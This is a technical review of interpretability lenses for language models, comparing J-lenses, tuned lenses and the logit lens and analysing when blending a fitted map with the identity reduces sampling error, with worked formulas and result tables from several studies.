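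Splitting by document does not reveal errors from the choice of corpus. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted J-lenses for Ministral-3-8B to separate sets of 100 texts. Two lenses fitted to texts in the same language had different top tokens on 1% to 10% of 80 test prompts, depending on the layer. An English lens and a Chinese lens differed on 64% to 100%. Comparing half-samples of an English corpus, or testing on held-out English documents, would therefore make the lens look nearly settled. The held-out text should resemble the text that people will read with the lens.

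### One weight, or one for each layer or direction

A single weight for the whole model is hard to justify. The errors of the identity and the fitted map both shrink toward the output. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the J-lens's systematic error, which comes from nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations, also shrinks toward the output. The best weight depends on the relative sizes of these errors, so it could rise or fall with depth.

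Each layer can have its own weight, since estimating one takes only a modest amount of held-out text. One can smooth the weights by separately summing the numerators and denominators of the held-out formula over a layer and its two neighbours before dividing. This gives the most influence to layers where the two lenses differ most. It also avoids the 0/0 that the formula gives at the last layer, where the fitted map is the identity. Smoothing would be a mistake across a sudden change, such as the appearance of extreme coordinates at layer 4 of Pythia 12B. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the documents shows whether a jump in the weight between layers is larger than the noise.

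Different directions within a layer may also need different weights. Ostrow and colleagues define a direction's context coherence as the length of the model's average response to it across contexts, divided by the average length of the individual responses. This ratio is 1 if the model responds identically in every context. In four open models, they found that coherence declined steadily from the J-lens's strongest directions to its weakest.

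Low coherence means high sampling error. If ρ now denotes the coherence, the variance of a single response is at least 1/ρ² − 1 times the squared length of the average response. Averaging over 100 independent contexts divides this variance by 100, so the sampling variance is at least 3% of that squared length when ρ = 0.5 and at least 99% when ρ = 0.1. A blend weight that suits a direction with ρ = 0.5 would leave one with ρ = 0.1 very noisy.

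Estimating 4,096 separate weights would bring back much of the noise that shrinkage is meant to remove. A compromise is to sort the directions into about ten groups, by eigenvalue or sampling variance, and give each group its own weight. The held-out formula then becomes a small regression of e on the ten parts of g.

### Different criteria give different weights

The first token in the worked example shows how much the choice of criterion matters. The blended vector is (1 + 3a, 4 − 3a) and the model's final vector is (2, 4). Squared error is lowest at a = 1/6. KL divergence depends only on direction here, and it falls to zero at a = 2/9, where the blend is (1.67, 3.33) and has the same direction as (2, 4). If the aim is instead to find an intermediate step in the model's reasoning, and "river" is that step, then a must be above 5/6 for "river" to rank first.

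Golub and colleagues' simulation shows a similar conflict between predicting well and estimating coefficients accurately. In one run at the lowest noise level, the penalty that gave the best predictions produced a coefficient error almost six times the minimum. Ranking words with a lens depends on accurate predictions, while analyzing the matrix's singular vectors depends on accurate coefficients.

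Yan and colleagues provide indirect evidence from real lenses. They built several versions of the J-lens for Qwen3-8B from the same 200 examples, keeping different subsets of the derivatives, and scored each version in two ways. The first score counts how many consecutive layers before the output rank the text's next token first. The second counts the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept appears in the top ten.

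| Derivatives kept | Next-token score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping only the same-position derivatives improves the next-token score but lowers the concept score. The identity enters the J-lens only through those derivatives, so dropping the others raises the identity's share of the matrix. But dropping them also removes the information they carry, so the result doesn't show what a blend with the identity would do.

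The model's final output may be the wrong standard for judging predictions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested models on sequences from a known random process, for which the correct next-token probabilities can be calculated. Tuned-lens readings from the early and middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the models' final outputs were. A blend weight chosen to match the final output could therefore move such a reading away from the correct probabilities.

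When the goal is to find intermediate concepts, one can choose the weight using prompts whose hidden step is known. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the J++-lens's weights were chosen this way. With few prompts, a weight can easily score best by luck. Suppose 32 settings each have a true success rate of 40%, and their results on 50 prompts are independent. The best of them will score about 54% on average. The overestimate would be smaller in a search over one weight, because neighbouring weights give similar results, but choosing a separate weight for every layer makes it larger.

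The prompts may also favour one kind of task. Of the seven versions of the lens that Yan and colleagues compared, the one that kept only later positions had the lowest average concept score but the highest score on multi-step reasoning. Choosing a lens on that task alone would therefore have meant picking the worst one overall. It is fairer to choose the weight on some kinds of task and report the results on others.

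## Evidence from lenses trained to predict the output

To test the sampling explanation directly, one would fit one map, blend it with the identity at many weights, and repeat this with more data. Training the same tuned lens with several strengths of weight decay would come close. The available evidence is less direct. Belrose and colleagues, Yom Din and colleagues, and Krojer and colleagues compare a fitted lens with the logit lens, which are the two ends of the blend. *RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) compares fitted maps with the identity as ways of letting a model skip layers on long prompts. It also tries nine strengths of ridge penalty, but the penalty pulls the map toward zero rather than the identity.

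### What the two ends reveal about a blend

If the fit is unbiased, the fitted map has a lower squared error than the identity when V is less than B. The best weight on the identity is below a half under the same condition, so comparing the two errors shows only whether that weight is above or below a half.

The sample size narrows this down. For a regression lens with Gaussian inputs, setting the earlier formula for V equal to B shows that the fitted map wins when the share of r (the sum of what the remaining layers add) that a linear map can predict is greater than

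q = d / (n − 1)

The same q is the fraction of the fitted map's total squared error that comes from sampling. Suppose the identity's total error on held-out text is x times the fitted map's. The best weight is then

a = q / (x − 1 + 2q)

and the best blend lowers the fitted map's total error by a fraction a × q. The gain over the better of the two lenses is largest when they tie, and even then it is only q/2.

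The table gives q for four fits, first counting every token as an independent example and then counting every text or image as one example. These values are derived from the published sample sizes. They are only a rough guide for the tuned lenses, which minimise KL divergence instead of squared error.

| Fit | Vector entries | Tokens | q, independent tokens | q, one example per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
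| Tuned lens, Pythia 6.9B (Belrose and colleagues) | 4,096 | 65.5 million | 0.00006 | 0.13 |
| Regression lens, GPT-2 (Yom Din and colleagues) | 1,600 | 9,000 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Tuned lens, image patches in OLMo-7B (Krojer and colleagues) | 4,096 | 1.15 million | 0.004 | no limit |
| Ridge map, Llama-3.1-8B (Johnston and Smith) | 4,096 | 834,541 | 0.005 | no limit |

The last two samples contain only 2,000 images and 71 documents, both fewer than the number of vector entries, so the formula gives no upper limit on the sampling error. The size of the error then depends on c, the correlation between the error products of two tokens from the same image or document. With c at 0.05, the image patches would be equivalent to about 39,000 independent tokens, and q would be 0.11. The 71 documents average nearly 12,000 tokens each, so the same c would make them equivalent to only about 1,400 independent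 tokens, too few for ordinary least squares. But most pairs of tokens in a long document are far apart, so their average correlation is probably much lower. With c at 0.001, the documents would be equivalent to about 65,000 independent tokens, and q would be 0.06.

### Clear gains on ordinary text

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens of held-out text for each model. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, its predictions had lower perplexity than the logit lens's throughout and varied less from model to model. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens also had lower perplexity when both lenses included the model's last layer. It was much less biased toward particular words than the logit lens.

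These results fit the rule, because with q at 0.13 or less, the fitted lens should do better wherever a linear map can predict a modest share of r. They are only a weak test of it, since almost any account of the later layers would predict the same result with this much data. Part of the gain comes from the offset, which has only one value per vector entry and so needs little data to fit.

The tuned lens could match the output by relying on features that the model ignores. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal from a layer's vector changes the lens's output most, then for the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Removing a direction means replacing the vector's component along it with that component's average value. They then removed the same directions from the running model. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and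 on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

This is better evidence about sampling error than the perplexities are. If the fitted deviation from the identity were mostly noise, the lens would probably respond to some directions that have little effect on the model. A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, replaced the part of the vector along the ten most influential directions with the same part from another text. At every layer, the resulting change in the tuned lens's output was somewhat closer to the change in the model's output than the logit lens's was.

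Yom Din and colleagues used far fewer examples, so sampling error should matter more for their maps. They fitted separate maps for GPT-2 and BERT, a model that fills in masked words, and tested both sets on 3,000 other sentences. The fitted maps predicted later vectors better than the identity did throughout both models.

The fitted lens also produced better words than the logit lens. In GPT-2's early layers, its top word matched the model's for 28% to 45% of sentences. Up to layer 44 of 48, its match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's. In BERT's first ten layers, the logit lens's top word was almost never among the model's top ten. The team read the top five words at each of BERT's 25 levels for 50 sentences and judged 85.4% of the fitted lens's words grammatically plausible, compared with 52.8% of the logit lens's.

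The fitted map beat the identity, so by the formula a linear map can predict more than 18% of r in GPT-2 and more than 11% in BERT. The threshold is lower for BERT because its vectors have only 1,024 entries. The best weight on the identity is therefore below a half in both models, and the best blend would lower the squared error by at most 9% in GPT-2 and 6% in BERT.

The likely gain is smaller still. Suppose the fitted map explains 80% of the variance of GPT-2's final vectors at some layer and the identity explains 60%, so that x = 2. The best weight is then 0.13, and the blend lowers the squared error by about 2%. Regression lenses fitted on 9,000 sentences are among the smallest published fits, and even there sampling error could account for only a modest improvement. It could not explain a blend that cut the error by a quarter.

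### Small gains and losses

The tuned lens beats the logit lens less consistently when used for purposes other than predicting the output. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which a lens's top answer to a question stops changing, and compared this with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to the same question. The two should rise together if harder questions take more layers. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of eleven tasks. Its correlation was much higher for judging whether two questions are duplicates (0.585, against −0.340 for the logit lens), but the logit lens did better on the RTE test of whether one sentence implies another (0.347, against 0.156 for the tuned lens).

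Both lenses can also be used to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the harder science questions of ARC-Challenge, the scores were 0.81 and 0.80. In a test of editing models to produce less toxic text, the tuned lens did better than the logit lens on OPT-125M and as well as the logit lens on the other models.

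Sampling error is unlikely to explain the ties and losses, because the same training recipe used tens of millions of tokens and gave large gains on other tasks. Success on the tasks without gains more likely depends on something other than a close match to the final output.

Krojer and colleagues' results on image patches are harder to interpret. They trained tuned lenses for four of their nine pairings of a language model with an image encoder, choosing the three on which the logit lens had done worst and the one on which it had done best. The table shows the share of patches for which GPT-5 found at least one of the lens's top five words relevant, averaged over layers.

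| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% |

The changes for the two LLaMA pairings are too small to mean much. The main evaluation used 100 patches at nine layers, or 900 judgements for each lens. If the tuned-lens scores also come from 900 judgements each, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 8% is about 1.3 percentage points, even if the judgements are independent. The 9.1-point loss with OLMo is much larger than that.

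Sampling error from so few images could have caused the damage from the OLMo lens, but the pattern across layers fits this explanation poorly. The damage occurred in layers 24 to 31, not in the early layers. V is proportional to σ², the unpredictable part of what the remaining layers add, so it should usually fall toward the output, where few layers remain. Sampling error would explain the late damage only if the last few layers change the patch vectors greatly and unpredictably.

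The mismatch between the lens's training goal and the judge's question is a simpler explanation for the losses. Near the output, the logit lens scored 60% to 80% for OLMo with all three encoders, so the late vectors contained many descriptive words before the trained lens changed them.

Patch vectors also change slowly. Their cosine similarity with the vectors that entered the language model often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text it is often below 0.4 by layer 4. The best weight depends on the ratio of the predictable to the unpredictable part of r, so slow change doesn't necessarily favour the identity. If both parts are small, both lenses have small errors, but the best weight can still take any value.

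Even the best blend might not have been a good lens for this task. When Krojer and colleagues compared patch vectors with stored vectors of words in captions, they found relevant words for 62% to 77% of patches in the same four pairings. The patch vectors therefore held descriptive information that both ends of the blend mostly failed to recover. The problem may be the model's output step, which all blends share.

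Yes-or-no questions leave a blend less room to change the reading. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, study such questions through the log-odds of the two answers. The log-odds equal the dot product of the normalized final vector with v, the difference between the two answers' unembedding rows. The logit lens applies the same dot product to a normalized middle-layer vector. For a fitted lens without an offset, and a model that uses RMSNorm, the answer from a blend depends only on the sign of

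(1 − a) (Ŵh · v) + a (h · v)

If both lenses favour the same answer, every blend does too. When they disagree, a blend gives the answer of the lens with the larger weighted score. A blend can therefore be more accurate than either lens if each tends to give larger scores when it is right. This gain would come from the lenses making different mistakes, and it could remain even with unlimited data. But if two lenses agree on 98% of questions, no blend can be more than two percentage points more accurate than either.

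### How much the deviation from the identity matters at each depth

Johnston and Smith use maps inside a running model, which processes most of a long prompt only up to a chosen layer, the split. A separate map for each later layer then predicts that layer's input from the vector at the split. The layer uses this prediction to compute its keys and values, which later tokens use through attention. The last 4,096 tokens of the prompt run through every layer. A simpler method replaces the maps with the identity, so every later layer receives the vector at the split unchanged.

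This shows how much the fitted deviation from the identity improves the model's performance, but it doesn't measure the distance between the matrices. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Extra loss is the increase in prediction error over the full model, in nats per token, on tokens that the model cannot copy from earlier text. An increase of 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10%. Retrieval is the share of facts that the model could find in the part of the prompt that skipped layers, for prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

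| Layers before the split | Extra loss, fitted | Extra loss, identity | Retrieval, fitted | Retrieval, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 32 | 1.006 | 0.505 | 60.7% | 11.6% |
| 16 of 32 | 0.085 | 0.563 | 96.1% | 83.6% |
| 20 of 32 | 0.030 | 0.406 | 98.7% | 95.0% |

The fitted maps' advantage over the identity in retrieval shrinks from 49 percentage points to 4 as the split moves toward the output. On Qwen3-8B, the advantage is 50 points when 13 of the 36 layers come before the split and 0.2 points when 22 do. So the identity is a much better substitute for a few layers than for many, at least for retrieving facts. This pattern is hardly visible in the extra loss on Qwen3-8B, which at the earlier split is 0.044 for the fitted maps and 0.026 for the identity.

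In Llama's row for 12 layers, the identity has half the extra loss of the fitted maps, but the details point to a systematic error rather than too much sampling error. The fitted maps are far better than the identity at retrieval, and they match the full model's word probabilities more closely when it continues a text. They did worse than leaving out the skipped layers' keys and values on 32 of the 36 documents of 64,000 tokens or more, but on none of the 90 shorter ones. The longest text used for fitting had about 28,000 tokens.

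Johnston and Smith traced most of the loss to the keys. Replacing the predicted keys with exact ones removed 97% of the loss, and just rescaling the predicted keys by a ratio measured on the last part of the prompt removed half. Llama doesn't normalize its keys, so an error in their length directly changes how much attention a token receives. More text of the same kind would not correct this error. A blend might do well at this split because each end of the blend is better on one of the two measures, but V/(V + B) would not explain that result.

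A comparison with SwiftKV, a method from another team, helps bound the effect of sampling error at the halfway split. SwiftKV trains its replacement projections on about 680 million tokens, roughly 800 times as many as the ridge maps used. With the same last 4,096 tokens run in full, its extra loss is 0.061 nats, 0.024 less than the ridge maps'. Some of that improvement probably comes from training SwiftKV to reproduce the original model's behaviour. Even if all of it came from lower sampling error, it would be only a twentieth of the 0.478 nats that the ridge maps gain over the identity. This is consistent with a small best weight, which the rule predicts when q is small and a linear map can predict much of r.

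### A penalty that pulls toward zero

The ridge penalty in these maps shrinks rarely used directions toward zero rather than toward the identity. Johnston and Smith set its strength to λ times the average eigenvalue of H Hᵀ, after subtracting the means, and chose λ = 0.03 for Llama. A direction with a hundredth of the average eigenvalue then keeps a quarter of its fitted value. The other three quarters are lost, so the prediction moves toward the average vector for that layer. A penalty toward the identity would replace them with three quarters of the unchanged direction.

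The comparison was therefore between the identity and a map already shrunk toward a different target. Shrinking toward the identity might have given a better map than either, especially at late splits, where the identity alone works fairly well.

The choice of λ also gives a rough check on the sampling theory. For a penalty toward zero, the best k in a given direction v is σ² divided by the squared length of W*v. If W* roughly preserves lengths and the noise in each coordinate is as large as the input's variance, the best λ for independent tokens is about d/n, or 0.005. The search scored candidates by how closely the predicted keys and values matched the true ones on five held-out documents. It picked 0.03 for Llama and mostly 0.01 for Qwen3-8B.

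Values of λ above 0.005 would be expected if tokens from the same document provide less information than independent ones. A sixfold increase in λ would make Llama's 834,541 tokens equivalent to about 140,000 independent ones. But noise larger than the input's variance would also raise the best λ, and the search could not determine the best λ precisely, because the next-best candidate's cosine similarity was within about 0.0004 of the winner's.

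A difference this small may not affect the model's performance. During development, Johnston and Smith tried eight corrections to the predicted keys and values on a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The best one reduced the relative error of the attention output by 8.6% on average, and reduced it on all 23 prompts they tested. When they ran this correction in the full model, the loss changed by 0.001 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.006.

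## Evidence from averaged Jacobians

Sampling error is easier to study in the J-lens than in the trained lenses because the variance of the J-lens matrix is inversely proportional to the number of independent texts. An engineer has also blended a J-lens with the identity in a blog post, but no research paper seems to have reported doing so.

### What varies from text to text

The post *Anthropic's J-Lens* describes how to compute the matrix J for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 entries. The procedure runs a text through the model, picks one coordinate of the final vector and adds up its values at all positions. A single backward pass then gives the derivative of that sum with respect to every vector in the earlier layers. For each position in a middle layer, the derivative is one row of the Jacobian, summed over that position and all later ones. Repeating the pass for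 all 1,024 coordinates and averaging the rows over positions and texts gives J. The same passes produce the matrices for every layer. Each 128-token text took about 22 seconds on one GPU.

For a given text, these derivatives are exact apart from rounding, so the sampling error comes from the choice of texts. The later layers' response to a small change depends on which earlier positions they attend to and which of their neurons are active, and both depend on the context.

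Some code adds a second source of error. *jspace-lenses*, a set of J-lenses for two models, uses 32 random projections per text instead of one pass per coordinate. For a random vector z with entries of 1 and −1, the matrix z(zᵀJ) equals J on average but is very noisy for any single z. If each of the 1,000 texts gets fresh random vectors, the projections alone give the Llama-3.1-8B lens an error variance of at least

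(4,096 − 1) / (32 × 1,000) ≈ 13%

of J's squared length, counting all directions equally. If the true deviation from the identity made up half of that squared length, the best weight on the identity would be 0.13/(0.13 + 0.5), or about 0.2. So this is a published J-lens for which sampling theory predicts a useful gain from blending, although nobody seems to have tried it.

### Average slopes and regression slopes

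The rule V/(V + B) assumes that the fitted map equals W* on average. Whether the J-lens does so depends on how an average derivative relates to a least-squares fit. Take a single number h with a normal distribution, mean μ and variance s², and let f(h) be the final value. The slope of the normal density p is −p(h)(h − μ)/s². Integrating by parts,

average of f′(h) = ∫ f′ p dh = −∫ f p′ dh = average of f(h)(h − μ)/s² = Cov(f, h)/s²

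The last expression is the slope of the least-squares line. Yan and colleagues use the vector version, which Stein published in 1981. If h is Gaussian and y = f(h), the average Jacobian is exactly Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹, which is the map of a regression lens with an offset.

Yan and colleagues also give the exact gap for other distributions. For a Gaussian, the gradient of the log density is −Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ). Let ε(h) be the difference between the true gradient and this one. Then

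W* − average Jacobian = average of (f(h) − mean of f) ε(h)ᵀ

The gap is zero if h is Gaussian or f is linear, so the two maps differ only when the activations are non-Gaussian and the later layers are nonlinear.

Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from Gaussian. They have heavy tails, and a few entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This objection undermines the equality but not the formula for the gap.

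A small example shows how much heavy tails can matter. Suppose an entry of h has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of tokens and 10 for the other 1%, with a normal distribution centred on zero in each group. The later layers level off for large inputs, so their average slope is 0.7 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. The J-lens weights the groups by their number of tokens, which gives 0.69. Least squares also weights them by their squared size:

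(0.99 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 100 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100) ≈ 0.40

The least-squares slope has lower squared error overall, but 0.69 is much closer to the right slope for an ordinary token. A J-lens can therefore be "biased" as a regression and still give better readings on most text.

Another gap remains even if everything is linear and Gaussian, because y depends on the context as well as on h. Suppose y = A h + C g, where g stands for information that attention brings in from earlier positions. The Jacobian with respect to h is A, but the regression map is

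A + C Cov(g, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The regression attributes to h the effects of whatever context tends to accompany it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, draws a similar contrast in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. When a model processes the concept of basketball, a regression predicts what the final layer will contain, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian estimates what a slightly stronger basketball signal would make the model more likely to say. Nanda thinks this is why the J-lens is better at showing what a layer holds now. If so, choosing the blend weight to minimise the error in y would penalise the J-lens for one of its strengths.

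There are smaller mismatches too. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that averaging Jacobians of the final vector differs from averaging derivatives of the word scores, because the derivative of the final normalization depends on the context. J therefore gives texts with long final vectors more weight than their influence on the words justifies. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) points out that the Jacobian also measures the effect of changes that move a vector away from those that real text produces. The data used to fit a regression contain no such changes.

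### Which directions survive averaging

Write the Jacobian for one text as I + D, where D comes from the later layers. The identity is the same in every text, but D varies, so averaging keeps the identity whole and cancels part of D. The J-lens is therefore already closer to the identity than a typical single-text Jacobian is. (This applies to versions of J that include the effect of a position on itself.)

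Ostrow and colleagues work out which directions survive averaging by splitting the length of J v, for a direction v, into a product of three factors. Magnitude is the average size of the final vectors' response to a change along v. Lag coherence measures how consistent that response is across later positions, and context coherence measures how consistent it is across texts. If a direction has a magnitude of 4, a lag coherence of 0.5 and a context coherence of 0.25, then J v has a length of 0.5, one eighth of the average size of the individual responses.

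The experiment used held-out text from one dataset and the middle layer of each of four open models. Context coherence, lag coherence and magnitude all fell from the J-lens's strongest directions to its weakest. Directions from principal component analysis and from two methods for finding slowly changing signals showed much less of this ordering.

They also trained small transformers on sequences with known hidden states. In one task, a key in the previous token determines whether the next observation shows a state or its opposite. If the key reverses half of the observations, an ideal predictor's derivatives are positive and negative equally often and average to zero, even though the state matters every time. The trained transformers were more coherent than the ideal predictor in this case, but less coherent when the relation between observation and state never changed.

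Averaging over more text cannot recover a feature that cancels in this way, because it only makes the estimate of zero more precise. Blending in some of the identity would restore the feature at any sample size, but it would improve the reading only if the feature's direction in the middle layer is similar to its direction at the output.

### The logit lens wins on GPT-2

A re-implementation of the J-lens was compared with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium. The derivatives it computed matched the measured effects of small changes to the network to about one part in a million. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next word on 60 held-out prompts.

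On the small model, the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for the right word was between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in early layers and fell to about 5 to 38 only in the last two. On the medium model, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and at the remaining layer the two median ranks were 220 and 221.

The J-lens also did worse at predicting words further ahead, even though averaging over later positions should help it there. At layer 9 of the small model, it trailed by 8 to 9 nats on each of the next five tokens, a factor of at least about 3,000 in probability. On the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 nats on the first token to 7.3 on the fifth, but it was smaller than the small model's gap at every distance, so there is no clear sign in this test that the J-lens gets worse with scale.

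The J-lens was fitted on only 30 sequences, so sampling error could have explained why it did worse than the identity. Refitting on 150 sequences should cut the variance to a fifth, but the results barely changed. The J-lens still did worse at every layer, with a median rank of 11,184 at layer 0 and 405 at layer 8. For sampling error alone to keep an unbiased map behind the identity at 150 sequences, V at 30 sequences would have to be more than five times B. Refitting should have visibly reduced an error that large.

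Leaving out the first positions of each sequence had a much larger effect. The average of the early layers' median ranks was 8,320 with no positions left out, 1,937 with 16 left out and 408 with 32 left out. A model often treats the first few tokens differently from all others, and because every text has them, their influence on J does not average out. Leaving them out changes what J estimates, which suggests that much of the early-layer error was bias. The logit lens still did better at all 11 layers.

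### When a good rank means little

A lens can score well on rank just by favouring common words. Both lenses share a fixed term in GPT-2's output step, which had a correlation of 0.656 with log word frequency. Removing this term worsened the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. So most of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer came from word frequency, although the logit lens still beat the J-lens everywhere.

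GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and pure noise would usually rank the right one near the middle. A median rank of 40,992 means the lens ranked the right tokens lower than noise would. This again looks like bias, but it could still be sampling error, because a few coordinates in GPT-2's vectors are so large that one random error in J could lower the same tokens' ranks on most prompts. The J-lens's rank at layer 0 also differed between the frequency check (2,759) and the larger fit (11,184), so the early readings may be unstable.

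Another check set all but the largest 1% of J's entries to zero. This shrinkage made the J-lens win at 7 of the 11 layers, but its top five words were all filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. Most of the remaining entries belonged to two known outlier coordinates. A blend could also win with filler as its top words, so any test of blending needs to examine the words as well as their ranks.

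GPT-2 may be an unusually favourable case for the identity, since Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works reasonably well there but fails on several other models. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, compares the logit lens with a J-lens fitted on 100 prompts, both applied to Qwen3.5-0.8B. A lens scores higher when a target word or intermediate concept becomes readable earlier and at more depths.

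| Test | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multi-step facts | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Several languages | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens outperforms the other lens on all six tests, though both almost fail the last two. This Qwen model is only about twice the size of GPT-2 medium, so size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The tests also differ in whether the goal is to predict the model's next word or to find an intermediate concept.

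### Adding the identity to a J-lens

*Anthropic's J-Lens* reads GPT-2 medium with J + λ I. The final normalization removes the overall scale, so this is the same lens as a blend with the weight

a = λ / (1 + λ)

The plain J-lens again did worse than the logit lens at matching the next word. Adding more of the identity steadily improved the readings at all layers. At layer 12, the blend scored 0.294 and the logit lens scored 0.275. This seems to be the only reported case of a J-lens blend that beats both the plain J-lens and the logit lens.

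As λ grows without limit, the blend approaches the logit lens. The score at layer 12 must therefore peak somewhere and fall back to 0.275, so the steady improvement can hold only over a limited range of λ. The gain of 0.019 is also weak evidence because it comes from one layer of one small model and one measure of quality, and some of the post's tests used only 32 samples.

The post attributes the problem to a few directions that J amplifies about ten times as much as the residual stream's direct path does. These directions have more to do with grammar and punctuation than with content. Adding λ times the identity to J makes the gains more even. For example, if J multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 1, without turning either, the ratio of their gains falls from 10 to (10 + λ)/(1 + λ).

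| λ | Blend weight a | Ratio of the two gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.8 |

The post also reports that 90% of J's energy was spread over 562 to 858 of its 1,024 singular directions, depending on the layer. By a rough calculation, this fits the diagnosis if about 6 to 36 directions have a gain of ten and the rest a gain of one. Reducing only those large gains might work better than a blend, which also weakens useful corrections in the other directions.

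If this explanation is right, the blend corrects a bias. More text would make the estimates of the strong directions more precise but would not make those directions weaker. The strong directions also put W* further from the identity, which increases B in the formula V/(V + B), so the weight on the identity would be smaller under sampling theory. The post did not repeat the blend with different numbers of texts, which would have tested the explanation. Its value of λ may not suit other models, since *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that rescaling a layer's residual stream can change the scale of J without changing what the model computes.

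### How many texts are enough

Nanda's review cites comparisons in the original J-lens paper showing that a J-lens fitted on 10 prompts is almost as good as one fitted on 1,000, and that even a single prompt gives a respectable lens. Nanda's team fitted a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They reproduced the original findings on multilingual prompts and misspelled words but not those on poetry or arithmetic, possibly because of their own errors or the model's weaker abilities. They also fitted a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on only four prompts. It seemed to do reasonably well, though they did not check it carefully.

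Sampling theory gives similar results. The earlier estimate for Olmo 3, which assumed that the deviation from the identity makes up half of the matrix's squared length, extends to other numbers of prompts as follows.

| Prompts | Best weight on the identity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 |

If sampling error is the only problem, a blend should therefore help a one-prompt lens considerably but barely help a hundred-prompt lens. Early layers may need more shrinkage. In GPT-2 medium, the error at layer 4 was about four times the error at layer 20, so the variance was about sixteen times as large. Multiplying the variance in the table by sixteen would raise the weight for 100 prompts to about 0.1.

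*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses for Qwen3-VL-8B on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts, and compared the directions each lens assigns to words at different layers. The broad division between early and late layers was visible with one prompt, and the pattern at 100 closely resembled the one at 1,000. But this is weak evidence that small fits are accurate. The matrices for neighbouring layers come from the same texts and share most of their backward pass, so their errors are probably similar, and two layers can look alike even if both matrices are noisy.

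*JLD* tested a vision model's lens on its task of predicting how different two images look to people. The main directions from ten images had an overlap of only 0.877 with those from 100 images, but the correlation with human judgements changed by less than 0.002. Ending the derivatives at the next block instead of the final output mattered more, lowering the overlap to 0.510.

A poorly chosen target can also make a lens fail, even with plenty of data. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* used 1,000 prompts for Ouro, a model that runs its vectors through the same layers four times. A lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation in the first three loops, because the effect of a small change died out between loops. Fitting a separate lens aimed at the end of each loop fixed the problem.

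### Changing which Jacobians count

Researchers have improved the J-lens in three ways that do not add the identity. The simplest is Yan and colleagues' energy filter, which keeps only the pairs of positions whose Jacobians have the most energy (the sum of their squared entries). Keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the concept score from 18.71 to 22.14. Keeping the top half did not improve it (18.60), and keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.45. Multilingual prompts contributed about 40% of the gain, while the score for multi-step reasoning fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35.

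Yan and colleagues' filter drops the smallest Jacobians, which they describe as noise. This probably does little to reduce sampling error, because the variance that a matrix contributes depends on its squared size. Many small matrices can still shift the average if they point the same way, so the filter seems to help by removing a systematic contribution that hides the concepts.

### Changing the backward pass

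The R-lens changes how the derivatives pass through each layer. The reason for doing so is easiest to see with only one MLP block left before the output. (An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each position separately.) The block normalizes its input, so making h longer does not change F(h), the vector that the block adds. The derivative of F along h itself is therefore zero, and

(I + ∂F/∂h) h = h

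The exact Jacobian, applied to the vector at which it was computed, omits everything the block adds and gives the same reading as the logit lens. Averaging over texts weakens this effect because J is then applied to vectors other than those it was computed from, but even with more text, the derivative at h does not describe all of F(h).

The R-lens treats the normalization's divisor and part of the activation function as constants during the backward pass. Where the block multiplies two vectors, the R-lens splits the credit evenly between them. For an MLP block without offsets, these rules turn the result above into h + F(h), the correct output. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides both lenses for eight models, computed with the same estimator except for the backward pass.

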